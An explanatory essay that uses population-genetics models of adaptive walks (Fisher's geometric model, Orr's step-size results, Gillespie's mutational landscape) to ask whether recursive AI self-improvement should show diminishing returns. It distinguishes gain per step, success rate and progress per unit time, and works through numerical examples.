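# Diminishing Returns in AI Self-Improvement: What Adaptive Walk Models Predict

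## Recursive self-improvement, adaptive walks and three meanings of diminishing returns

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps produce a better successor, which then helps produce the next one. Some people expect each generation to arrive sooner or improve more than the one before. Others expect diminishing returns. Evolutionary biologists have a mathematical theory of a superficially similar process called the adaptive walk. This is a sequence of single genetic changes, each of which persists because it raises the organism's fitness. In the best-known models, the gains shrink as the organism nears the best design it can reach. Whether the same should hold for AI depends on how closely the two processes resemble each other and on what "diminishing returns" means, since people use the phrase for at least three different things.

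### From Good's argument to the present term

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can build a machine more intelligent than any that humans can build. If humans built the first machine, the second must be more intelligent than the first, and the same reasoning then applies to the second.

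This gives a sequence of ever more intelligent machines but leaves open how much each one gains. An explosion requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail. For example, a 10 per cent increase might yield only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even compounded for ever, those increases would never make a machine more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise the same doubt about Good's "unquestionably", since the explosion may never come if new ideas become harder to find or a scarce input limits the loop.

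The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Its exact origin is unclear, but Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it in writings from 2001 onwards about "seed AI". According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky meant that the system must expand its capacity to improve, not merely get better at its tasks.

By 2026 "recursive self-improvement" had no agreed meaning. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, attributes the loosest usage to Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, who apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet". In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert also requires acceleration, in a closed loop where each model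 brings bigger improvements than the last and nothing is lost to friction. Anthropic's Jack Clark, quoted in Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), distinguishes a "maximalist" version, the autonomous design of a successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI labs.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes what may be the strictest criterion. Each successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue down a chain of systems.

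If recursive self-improvement means acceleration, or improvement that keeps getting easier, then a process with shrinking and slowing gains is ruled out by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. The broad meaning, in which each system merely helps to produce a better successor, leaves open whether gains shrink and slow. The stronger possibility then needs a separate name. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth that speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

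The broad meaning also covers processes other than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process feeds back into itself. It does matter how the improver, the system that proposes changes, is related to the target, the system that undergoes them. An AI agent that keeps adding to its memory under a fixed rule changes the target but not the improver. By the test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the loop becomes recursive when a retained change alters how the next improvement is made, which makes the target the next improver.

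### Mutation, selection and the adaptive walk

A mutation is a heritable change in an organism's genetic material. Fitness is reproductive success, usually relative to some reference type, and selection is the tendency of fitter types to become more common because they leave more offspring. A mutant's selection coefficient is its proportional fitness advantage over its parent type. If the mutant has fitness 1.10 and the parent type has 1.00, the coefficient is 1.10/1.00 − 1 = 0.10. An advantageous mutation can still disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry it. A mutation reaches fixation when the whole population carries it.

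A fitness landscape assigns a fitness value to every possible design. Suppose an organism has three genetic sites, each either 0 or 1, giving eight possible genotypes. Genotype 000 has fitness 1.00. Its neighbours, the genotypes one mutation away, are 100 (fitness 1.10), 010 (1.06) and 001 (1.02). The genotypes two mutations away are 110 (1.14), 101 (1.11) and 011 (1.07), and 111 has the highest fitness, 1.15. If mutations are rare enough that each one spreads through the whole population or disappears before the next one matters, the population moves across this landscape one genotype at a time.

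| Genotype | Fitness | Neighbours with higher fitness | Selection coefficient of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 2 of 3 | 0.036 |
| 110 | 1.14 | 1 of 3 | 0.009 |
| 111 | 1.15 | none | – |

The walk stops at 111 because no single mutation improves on it. That is what a peak is.

Both the size of the steps and the share of helpful mutations fall along this walk. The share of helpful mutations must reach zero at a peak, by definition, but the steps need not shrink on the way there. If genotypes with zero, one, two and three 1s have fitnesses of 1.00, 1.01, 1.05 and 1.15, the selection coefficients grow from 0.010 to 0.040 to 0.095 before the walk stops at the same peak. Shrinking steps are therefore a property of particular landscapes, and expecting them requires a reason to think that real landscapes are of that kind. Fisher's geometric model,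 in which a design has many traits and a single optimum, is the classic attempt to give such a reason.

### What "diminishing returns" can mean

In one sense, diminishing returns means that each accepted change adds less than the one before, as in Chalmers's series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent. Biologists also use the phrase more narrowly, in diminishing-returns epistasis, for changes in the effect of the same mutation. *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* describes mutations as systematically less beneficial on fitter genetic backgrounds. This can make steps shrink, but they can also shrink without it if an organism happens to acquire its most valuable mutations early.

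Shrinking improvements can add up to a limited or an unlimited total, depending on how fast they shrink. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) pointed out that an AI system might improve itself infinitely many times and still change by only a bounded amount overall. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replied that many series with shrinking terms grow without limit, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. But unlimited growth can still be very slow, since that series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10.

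Returns can also diminish in the sense that the success rate falls, meaning that a smaller share of attempted changes improves the design, however much the successful ones add. Writers often conflate this with a fall in gain per step. *CoEvoBench* (2026), which studies AI agents that repeatedly revise another AI system, reports that the first revision usually captures most of the improvement and that deeper development yields fewer new gains, and it calls both diminishing returns. Success rate and gain per step often fall together, as in the table above, but in the variant landscape the success rate fell while the gain per step rose.

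People who ask whether AI will take off usually care about progress per unit of time, which does not follow from either of the other quantities. For example, the designers (human or artificial) of an imaginary AI system might test changes one after another. Each accepted change gains 20 per cent less than the last and is twice as hard to find, but it also makes the next round of attempts four times faster.

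| Step | Gain, in points | Success rate | Time per attempt | Expected days for the step | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1 in 10 | 24 hours | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1 in 20 | 6 hours | 5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 1 in 40 | 1.5 hours | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1 in 80 | 22.5 minutes | 1.25 | 4.1 |

Gain per step has halved and gain per attempt has fallen to about a sixteenth of its starting value, while progress per day has quadrupled. If this pattern continued forever, the gains would sum to 50 points and the times to 20 days, so the system would accelerate until it reached a ceiling. But no laboratory can keep making its attempts four times faster. If the time per attempt stays at 22.5 minutes after step 4, the fifth step takes 2.5 days to gain 4.1 points, and progress per day falls back to 1.6 points.

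The same thing can happen across a whole economy. Sunehag points out that comparable advances can take more and more work while progress still accelerates in calendar time, provided that the work done per year grows faster than the difficulty. Most arguments about acceleration depend mainly on whether AI systems can supply that extra work themselves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold at the point where an improvement in research capability adds enough future productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress.

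Whether returns diminish also depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or percentage terms. A post about Good's argument from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes a machine whose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its present intelligence, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The post presents this as a case of diminishing returns, and the percentage growth rate does keep falling, but the machine gains slightly more intelligence each year than the year before. Economists who speak of acceleration normally mean the percentage rate.

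### The argument by analogy

With this vocabulary in place, the argument from evolution to AI is short:

1. Recursive self-improvement is an adaptive walk on a fitness landscape.
2. When an adaptive walk nears a peak, its steps shrink.
3. So the gains from recursive self-improvement will shrink.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. Premise 2 is about walks near a peak, so the argument must also assume that AI systems will get near one and that the peak will still be there when they do. Nobody knows how far away it might be. Chalmers thinks human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the limits of what is physically possible. If he is right, a walk could pass human ability long before its steps became small. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is about gain per step. To infer that AI progress will slow down in calendar time, the argument needs another premise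 about how quickly attempts are made.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, though. A mutation that helps a bacterium digest sugar does not usually make the bacterium better at producing useful mutations, whereas in recursive self-improvement a better target is supposed to become a better improver. Recursive self-improvement also needs a counterpart to natural selection, in which survival and reproduction separate good changes from bad ones. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, given that something must supply the signal that distinguishes them.

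Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. The feedback loop comes from Good and Yudkowsky, the shrinking steps come from population genetics, and the worry about diminishing returns comes from AI sceptics and economists, who mostly did not use fitness landscapes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) comes closest to combining them, but it soon abandons the adaptive walk. Harris argues that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, while an AI system may design a descendant that has little in common with it. Harris therefore replaces the walk with an infinite branching tree of programs, in which no lineage returns to an earlier design and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive.

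In that model, fitness need not rise at all. It rises to the highest reachable value if such a ceiling exists and every program has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that only ever copies itself. This result gives the population's eventual fitness, but not how large the successive gains are or how quickly they come. The ceiling is also an assumption, and when Harris removes it but keeps the locked copies, average fitness reaches arbitrarily high values.

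## Fisher's geometric model and the chance that a change helps

R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, set out his geometric model in about a page of his 1930 book, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, notes that biologists often cited the page but rarely used the model until the 1990s. The model is now a standard reference point for work on adaptation. It gives a purely geometrical reason why a good design should be harder to improve than a bad one. Nothing in the model depends on DNA, so in principle it could apply to anything that improves through random changes, including an AI system.

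### Designs as points in space

Fisher's geometric model describes a design with n numbers that can vary independently. For an organism, these might include the length of a bone and the thickness of a cell wall. The organism is then a point in n-dimensional space, and the combination of values that best suits the environment is another point, the optimum. Fitness depends only on the distance z between the two points and increases as z shrinks.

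A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. A random direction is almost never at an exact right angle to any of the axes, so every mutation changes every trait at least slightly. Biologists call the effect of one mutation on several traits pleiotropy, and this extreme version universal pleiotropy.

With two traits, one can draw the model on paper. One circle is centered on the optimum and passes through the present design. Every point inside it is an improvement. A second circle, of radius r, is centered on the present design, and the mutation lands somewhere on it. If r is tiny, the edge of the first circle looks almost straight at that scale, and nearly half of all mutations land inside it. If r is larger, the edge curves away and fewer land inside. If r is more than 2z, the diameter of the first circle, none do.

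In three dimensions, a mutation of length r at a distance z from the optimum has a chance of exactly ½(1 − r/2z) of being an improvement. If r is 0.1 and z is 1, the chance is 47.5 per cent. But Fisher was interested in far more than three dimensions. *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes for a reading group at Ghent University, quotes his original passage. Fisher thought that simple examples such as the giraffe's neck were misleading, because organisms have to match their environments "in a large number of different respects". Even a single organ like the eye has to match its environment in many more than three respects.

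### Deriving the probability

Let θ be the angle between the direction of the mutation and the direction of the optimum. By the law of cosines, the square of the new distance is

z² − 2zr cos θ + r²

The mutation helps if this is less than z², which happens when cos θ is greater than r/(2z). The chance that a random mutation helps is therefore the probability that a random direction has a cosine above that threshold.

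In many dimensions the answer is "not often". The squares of a direction's cosines with n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each of them averages 1/n, and a typical cosine is about 1/√n in size. With 100 traits, only about a tenth of a mutation's length points along the line to the optimum (and half the time it points the wrong way). Nearly all the rest is sideways movement, which takes the organism further from the optimum. When n is large, √n cos θ closely follows the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying both sides of the condition by √n therefore gives

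P(the change helps) ≈ 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n / 2z

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Tenaillon gives the formula for n above 10.

Take an organism with 100 traits and mutations of length 0.1. Then x is simply 0.5/z.

| Distance to optimum, z | x | Chance that a change helps | Attempts per helpful change | Length r that would keep the chance at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
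| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% | 6 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2% | 44 | 0.025 |

The success rate halves as the organism covers the first half of the distance, then falls to a seventh of that level over the next quarter. The mutations are the same throughout, but they become large relative to the remaining distance.

Having more traits also lowers the chance of improvement. At z = 1 and r = 0.1, the chance is 44 per cent with 10 traits, 31 per cent with 100, 6 per cent with 1,000 and about one in 3.5 million with 10,000.

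But the success rate does not have to fall. Only the ratio of r to z matters in the formula, so if mutations shrink in proportion to the gap, the chance of improvement stays the same. Each helpful change then moves a shorter distance towards the optimum. In this example, it closes about 0.6 per cent of the remaining gap on average, whatever the size of the gap. The model therefore predicts that either the success rate or the size of the changes must fall as the optimum gets closer. Organisms cannot easily choose which, but an improver that tunes its own step size might be able to.

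There is some direct evidence that success rates fall. Tenaillon cites work on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) in which as many as 20 per cent of mutations helped extremely unfit strains, while researchers detected no helpful mutations in highly fit strains. This fits Fisher's model, but it would also fit almost any landscape with a peak, including the three-site example in the previous section, which has no geometry. The phage result does not test the details of the formula, which is a much more specific claim than "improvements get rarer".

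### Small changes and Kimura's correction

Fisher concluded that adaptation must proceed by small changes. Hwang, Park and Krug (2017) state in *Genotypic Complexity of Fisher's Geometric Model* that a mutation has an appreciable chance of helping only if r is small compared with z/√n. The more complex the organism, the smaller its useful mutations have to be. In a University of Rochester news release, the evolutionary geneticist H. Allen Orr compares this to opening up a television. A few minor adjustments might do no harm and could even improve the picture, but rewiring the whole set almost certainly wouldn't improve it.

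This argument convinced many biologists that large mutations contribute little to adaptation, but the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out a gap in it in 1983. According to Discover's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?*, Fisher showed that small mutations are more likely to be favourable but not that they are more likely to spread through the population. The same piece describes how Orr and Jerry Coyne took up the point in 1992.

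Small mutations are often helpful, but even helpful mutations can disappear by chance while they are still rare, and small ones disappear most often. In a large population, a mutation with a small selection coefficient s escapes this early loss with a probability of only about 2s. If its advantage is 0.1 per cent, it has to arise about 500 times, on average, before it spreads once.

We can see how the two effects combine in the organism with 100 traits at z = 1. If fitness equals e^(−z²/2), a common choice in this literature, the selection coefficient of a small improvement is roughly z times the reduction in distance.

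| Length of mutation, r | Chance that it helps | Chance that a helpful one spreads | Number that spread per 1,000 mutations | Distance covered per 1,000 mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 46% | 0.3% | 1.4 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 1.3% | 4.0 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 2.1% | 3.3 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 3.0% | 0.7 | 0.018 |

The smallest mutations are the most likely to help, but they achieve almost nothing. Mutations of intermediate size are the most likely to spread, as Kimura pointed out. Adaptation is generally fastest with somewhat larger mutations, at x a little over 0.9, where about 18 per cent of mutations are helpful. A high success rate is therefore not a sign of rapid progress, since it may only mean that the changes are too small.

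The advantage of intermediate changes does not depend on Kimura's mechanism, although the mechanism increases the best length. If the organism lost no helpful mutations by chance, tiny changes would still be a poor choice because each would gain so little. The best length in this example would then be about 0.12, with a success rate of about 27 per cent.

### The cost of complexity

In 2000 Orr put Fisher's geometry and Kimura's correction together to calculate how fast a population adapts. The derivation in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* multiplies the chance that a mutation helps, the chance that a helpful one spreads, and the average distance that it covers if it does. The result is that the distance to the optimum shrinks, per mutation, by roughly

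(2r²/n) × M(x) × z

where M(x) is a quantity that starts at ½ when x is zero and falls towards zero as x grows. Since x itself grows with √n, adding traits slows adaptation twice over, once through the 1/n and once through M. Orr therefore concluded that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n. This is the cost of complexity.

This slowdown has three causes. As Fisher showed, a smaller share of mutations helps when there are more traits. The helpful ones also bring less benefit, by a factor of about 1/√n, because only a small part of their length points toward the optimum, and this makes them more likely to be lost by chance while they are still rare. Those that survive make less progress toward the optimum, again by a factor of about 1/√n. Multiplying these two factors gives the 1/n in the formula, and the smaller share of helpful mutations slows adaptation further.

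With r = 0.1 and z = 1, the three losses together make adaptation about six times slower when the number of traits rises from 25 to 100, and a further eleven times slower when it rises from 100 to 400. Choosing the best mutation length for each n speeds up adaptation at every n, but the best achievable speed still falls as 1/n². One of the three losses exists only because chance removes small improvements, so an improver that reliably kept them would slow down less with added complexity than Orr's populations do.

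n is hard to estimate for a real organism, and the estimates Tenaillon collects range from about 0.5 to 40. Fitting the model to the spread of mutation effects gives about 0.5 for bacteria, 1 for yeast and 3 for the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Methods based on beneficial or compensating mutations give 9 and 26 for the bacterium *E. coli*, and a third approach gives 10 and 40 for two viruses. An organism can't literally have half a dimension, and it would be odd if a virus had more independent traits than a worm. Tenaillon suggests that the lowest figures reflect the number of traits a typical mutation affects, rather than the organism's total. The 100 traits in the examples above are only illustrative.

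In a study that Tenaillon describes, Le Nagard and colleagues evolved artificial neural networks of different sizes to fit curves of varying difficulty, then estimated n for each. They found that n tracked the complexity of the task more closely than the size of the network. If this holds more widely, one cannot infer n from an AI system's parameter count, and a system with a trillion parameters need not have a trillionfold cost of complexity. The networks were small and the curves simple, so this result is only suggestive.

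### Does each change really disturb everything?

The most common reply to Orr is that universal pleiotropy is false. Organisms may be modular, meaning that each mutation affects only a limited group of related traits. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* simulates an extreme version, in which the genes for two traits are on different chromosomes and no mutation affects both.

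In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) tested whether modularity removes the cost of complexity by altering Orr's model in several ways, including letting mutations affect only some of the traits. They concluded that these changes can reduce the cost to a limited extent but that Orr's finding is robust.

A small example shows why. Suppose the 100 traits are divided into ten modules of ten, and each mutation, still of length 0.1, falls within one randomly chosen module. If every module is equally far from its own optimum, that distance is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The formula then gives x = 0.1 × √10 / (2 × 0.32) = 0.5, the same as before. Each mutation affects fewer traits, but the module it changes is also closer to its optimum, and the two effects cancel.

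Modularity helps more if the problems are concentrated. Suppose nine of the modules are already perfect and the whole gap lies in the tenth. Nine mutations in ten now hit a perfect module and can only do damage, so the success rate drops from 31 per cent to about 4 per cent. But the successes are nearly four times as valuable on average, and by Orr's method adaptation is about 1.8 times faster than it would be without modules. The 1/n factor remains, because a random mutation hits the module that needs improvement less often as the number of modules grows. Removing that factor would require a way to target the right module, which random mutation lacks.

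Günter Wagner and colleagues at Yale and Washington University gave a more radical reply. *Study questions 'cost of complexity' in evolution* (2008), a news release about their paper in *Nature*, reports that higher organisms have no cost of complexity. The team looked for regions of the genome that account for variation in many traits. Most regions affected few traits, and those that affected more traits did not affect each one less. The second finding matters because Orr held the total length of a mutation fixed, which would require a mutation that affects more traits to affect each of them less.

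Wang, Liao and Zhang extended the argument in 2010 with data from yeast, nematode worms and mice. *The adaptive space of complexity* reports that they found low pleiotropy, high modularity, and larger effects per trait for mutations that affect more traits. They added these patterns to the theory and predicted that adaptation is fastest at an intermediate level of complexity. They also argued that pleiotropy had promoted the evolution of complex organisms.

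Larger mutations could rescue complex organisms because they bring a bigger gain when they succeed, even though they are less likely to succeed under Fisher's formula. Suppose that a typical mutation moves each trait by 0.01. With 100 traits, its total length is 0.1 and it has a 31 per cent chance of helping at z = 1. With 400 traits, its length is 0.2 and the chance is 2 per cent, whereas it would have been 16 per cent if the length had stayed at 0.1. Up to a point, the bigger gain outweighs the lower chance of success, so an intermediate number of traits can be best, but this cannot continue as the number of traits rises. Tenaillon similarly concludes that there always seems to be some cost of complexity, because few random directions in a high-dimensional space point towards the optimum.

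The measurements also have a weakness that favours Orr's critics. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, reviews the evidence and confirms that the distribution of pleiotropy is L-shaped, with most genes affecting few of the traits that researchers measured. But nobody can measure all of an organism's traits, and natural selection responds to effects far too small to detect in a laboratory. Zhang gives the example of a population with an effective size of a million, where a change of 0.001 per cent in a fairly important trait can matter to selection, though almost no method could detect it. Studies that count only detectable effects therefore underestimate how many traits a gene affects. It seems safe to conclude that universal pleiotropy is wrong as a description of large effects, but it is much less clear whether most mutations also have tiny effects on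 all the other traits.

Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, tested the cost of complexity with genome sequences from wild mice, fruit flies and yeast. They estimated how strongly selection constrains each gene, grouped similar genes, and inferred for each group how many new mutations help or harm and how quickly helpful ones accumulate. Adaptation was slower in the mouse and the fly than in yeast, as Orr's argument would suggest. But the share of mutations that help did not follow the same order and was lowest in the fly. Within each genome, adaptation was usually fastest among genes under intermediate constraint, not among the least constrained.

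The comparison between species is weak support for Orr, because it covers only three species and their population sizes also differ. The study's estimates run from about 580,000 for the mouse to 9.4 million for yeast. Larger populations produce more mutations and lose fewer of the good ones by chance, so they might adapt faster whatever their complexity. The pattern within genomes is harder to explain by population size, and it suggests that what matters is the complexity of the individual change rather than of the whole organism. This version is also more useful for thinking about AI, because a system could have an enormous number of parts and still be easy to improve if its designers can change one part without disturbing the others.

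### What the model assumes

The formula is only as good as the picture behind it, and the picture leaves out a great deal:

- There is a single optimum and it never moves. If it does move, one of Orr's conclusions flips: complex organisms take smaller steps towards a fixed optimum, but in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* they take larger ones. If two optima compete, as in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, the organism stays persistently short of its target, by a distance that grows roughly with √n.
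- The traits are continuous and independent. Genomes are strings of discrete letters, as is computer code, and *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) explains that theorists had to rework Fisher's result for strings.
- All directions are alike. Mutations favour none of them, and fitness falls equally fast along each. If only ten of 100 traits have any real effect on fitness, the organism behaves as though n were ten.
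- The population keeps improvements and nothing else. In real populations slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread by luck. Hartl and Taubes (1998) showed that populations then hover near the optimum instead of reaching it, with average fitness below the maximum by (n + 1)/8N, where N is the effective population size. For 100 traits and a population of 1,000, the shortfall is about 1.3 per cent.
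- Mutations are rare enough to arrive one at a time, as in the three-site example.
- Mutations have some given length. Fisher worked out the chance of success for each length but, as *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out, did not discuss how common each length is. A prediction about a whole adaptive walk needs that information as well, which is where Orr's work on the size of successive steps comes in.
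- The source of the mutations stays the same. An organism close to the optimum draws its mutations from the same distribution as one far away, and has learned nothing from the journey about which directions are promising. Recursive self-improvement, if it works at all, breaks this assumption.

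## Orr's results on the size of successive steps

Fisher asked which mutations help and Kimura asked which of those spread, but both considered only a single step. In 1998 Orr worked out the sizes of steps over a whole walk towards a fixed optimum, with each step starting where the last one ended. On average, each step is smaller than the last by a nearly constant proportion. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that steps shrink during adaptive walks. But Orr later analysed a model based on DNA sequences, in which the gains can shrink, stay level or grow, depending on how good the best available mutations are.

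### A whole walk to a fixed optimum

*The evolutionary genetics of adaptation* (Orr, 1999) collects evidence that adaptation can involve a few genetic changes with large effects and many with small ones. For example, the major differences between maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte, involve as few as five regions of the genome. Geneticists had often assumed that adaptation involves a very large number of genes, each with a tiny effect. Orr wanted a theory that could predict the mixture of large and small effects.

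The 1998 analysis uses the same components as the cost of complexity calculation. The average distance that a spreading mutation moves the population determines the next starting point, and repeating the calculation from each new point gives the whole walk. The average step sizes form an approximately geometric sequence, in which each is a nearly constant fraction of the one before.

Orr also pooled the steps from entire walks and looked at how common each size was. Apart from the smallest steps, the sizes closely follow an exponential distribution. Small steps outnumber large ones, and each fixed increase in size makes a step rarer by about the same factor. (This has nothing to do with exponential growth.)

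Suppose that every step cuts the distance to the optimum by 20 per cent, and that the logarithm of fitness falls with the square of the distance, as in the previous section. The first step leaves 80 per cent of the distance and therefore 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the original gap in log fitness.

| Step | Distance left | Fitness gap left | Gain, as a share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 64% | 36% |
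| 2 | 0.64 | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 26% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 17% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 11% | 6% |

Each step is 20 per cent shorter than the last, but each gain is 36 per cent smaller, because fitness flattens near the optimum. If log fitness fell in proportion to distance from the optimum, the first three gains would be 20, 16 and 13 per cent. In both cases the population keeps getting closer to the optimum but never reaches it.

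### Why the details matter so little

Steps shrink geometrically because the problem is self-similar. If the typical length of a mutation is always the same fraction of the remaining distance to the optimum, a population that has covered half the distance faces a half-sized copy of its original problem. Mutations are as likely to be beneficial as before, and each step reduces the remaining distance by the same percentage on average.

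Orr's first analysis relied partly on this assumption, which is mathematically convenient but biologically doubtful. But some distributions give the same result without it. One example is a distribution in which all lengths up to some maximum are equally common. At a distance z, only mutations shorter than 2z can help, and all lengths up to 2z are equally common among those. When z halves, the range of potentially useful lengths also halves, and the lengths within it are still equally common. A larger share of mutations is then too long to help, so the success rate falls along with the step size.

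The shape of the fitness function matters little for a different reason. The selection coefficient of a small improvement is roughly the distance it covers multiplied by the steepness of log fitness at that point, which is the same for every mutation available there. A steeper slope therefore makes every helpful mutation more likely to spread by the same factor. This speeds up the walk without changing which mutation is likely to come next, but it does change how much fitness each step adds, as the example shows.

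In 1999 Orr dropped the assumption that mutations shrink with the distance to the optimum. In the new simulations, each organism had 25 traits and started at a distance of 1, and mutation lengths followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 throughout the walk. Orr pooled more than 12,000 steps from several hundred walks. The step sizes were still close to exponentially distributed, whether the walks stopped after 75, 90 or 95 per cent of the distance. A second distribution of mutations, with even more very small ones, gave the same result. The effects on single traits, which are what geneticists can measure, were also roughly exponential. Orr concluded that the pattern holds whenever small mutations are more common than large ones and the average mutation is small compared with the starting distance.

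This result describes how common each step size is, not the order in which the sizes occur. In these simulations the steps should shrink slowly at first, because the scarcity of long mutations limits their size more than the remaining distance does. By the formula in the previous section, the average mutation that spreads is only about a quarter shorter once the population has covered half the distance to the optimum. The steps shrink in proportion to the remaining distance only when that distance is well below the length of a typical mutation. So even in Fisher's model, a process that starts far from its optimum and moves in small steps can continue for a long time before the steps shrink noticeably.

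### The mutational landscape model

In the 1980s John Gillespie proposed the mutational landscape model, which replaces Fisher's continuous traits with DNA sequences. Orr (2002) used this model in *The Population Genetics of Adaptation* to study the size of successive steps.

A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 neighbours one mutation away, since each letter can change into three others. Sequences two mutations away take so long to arise and spread that the model excludes them. The population's present sequence was fitter than all its neighbours until the environment changed, and it is now the ith best. One of the i − 1 better sequences spreads through the population. This sequence has its own neighbours, almost all of them new, and the process repeats until no neighbour is better. The model has no traits, distances or central optimum. Each new neighbour's fitness is drawn at random from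 a distribution that stays the same throughout the walk.

Nobody knows what that distribution is, but Gillespie realised that we may not need to know. The present sequence is still near the top, so any better sequence must lie in the extreme right tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that many familiar distributions, including the normal, exponential and gamma, have similar tails. The amount by which values exceed a high enough threshold is approximately exponentially distributed. If the best sequence beats the second best by C on average, the second best beats the third by C/2, the third beats the fourth by C/3, and so on.

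Each better sequence has a chance of being the next to spread that is proportional to its selection coefficient. Averaged over all the possible gaps, the probability of moving from rank i to rank j is

(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/(i − 1)) / (i − 1)

From rank 10, the population moves to the best sequence 31 per cent of the time, to the second best 20 per cent of the time, and to the ninth best only 1 per cent of the time. To get the average rank, note that a term 1/k appears once for each rank from 1 to k. It therefore contributes the average of those ranks, which is (k + 1)/2. Averaging this over all values of k from 1 to i − 1 gives

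average new rank = (i + 2)/4

Under natural selection, a population at rank 10 moves to rank 3 on average. It would reach rank 1 if it always moved to the best available sequence, and rank 5 on average if it moved to a random improvement. Rank 3 is exactly halfway between these two.

The population loses some of this progress in rank. A sequence that ranked third in the old neighbourhood, behind two fitter sequences, should have about three fitter sequences among its 3,000 new neighbours. Each step therefore opens up some new improvements, though usually fewer than were available before it.

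Orr also proved that the average gain in fitness from rank i is 2C(i − 1)/i. This is 1.96C from rank 50, 1.8C from rank 10 and C from rank 2. Between ranks 50 and 2, the number of available improvements falls from 49 to 1, but the average gain falls by only about half. Returns in this model therefore diminish mainly because improvements become rarer, rather than because they become smaller.

The walks are also short, averaging 2.4 steps from rank 10 and 3.2 steps from rank 50 in Orr's simulations. As a result, the first step accounted for at least 30 per cent of the total gain on average, and the largest step for at least half. In Fisher's model, a single step usually covers little of the distance to the optimum. Orr suspects this is partly because that model has no last step.

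### A test with a virus

*An empirical test of the mutational landscape model of adaptation*, by Rokyta, Joyce and colleagues (2005), tested Orr's probabilities on a bacteriophage called ID11. They started 20 populations from the same ancestral genotype and repeatedly let each grow from about 10,000 phages to about 100 million. When a population's fitness had clearly risen, they sequenced its genome to identify the first mutation that had spread. They found nine different beneficial mutations and measured the fitness of each. If there were no other beneficial mutations, the ancestor was at rank 10, as in the example above.

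Fifteen of the 20 populations had moved to one of the four best mutations. Orr's probabilities imply 15.5, and a random choice among the nine mutations would give about 9. But the best mutation spread in only one population, while Orr's probabilities imply about six. The fourth-best mutation spread in six populations and the second-best in five, more than any others. Both were changes from the DNA letter C to T, which the researchers estimated to arise 8.5 times as often as the change from G to T that produced the best mutation.

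A test of the model's fit gave P = 0.10, so if the model were right, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large one time in ten. Rokyta and colleagues considered the fit inadequate, though the result does not reject the model at the usual 5 per cent level. Adding the different mutation rates to the model made the data 21 times more likely and raised P to 0.49.

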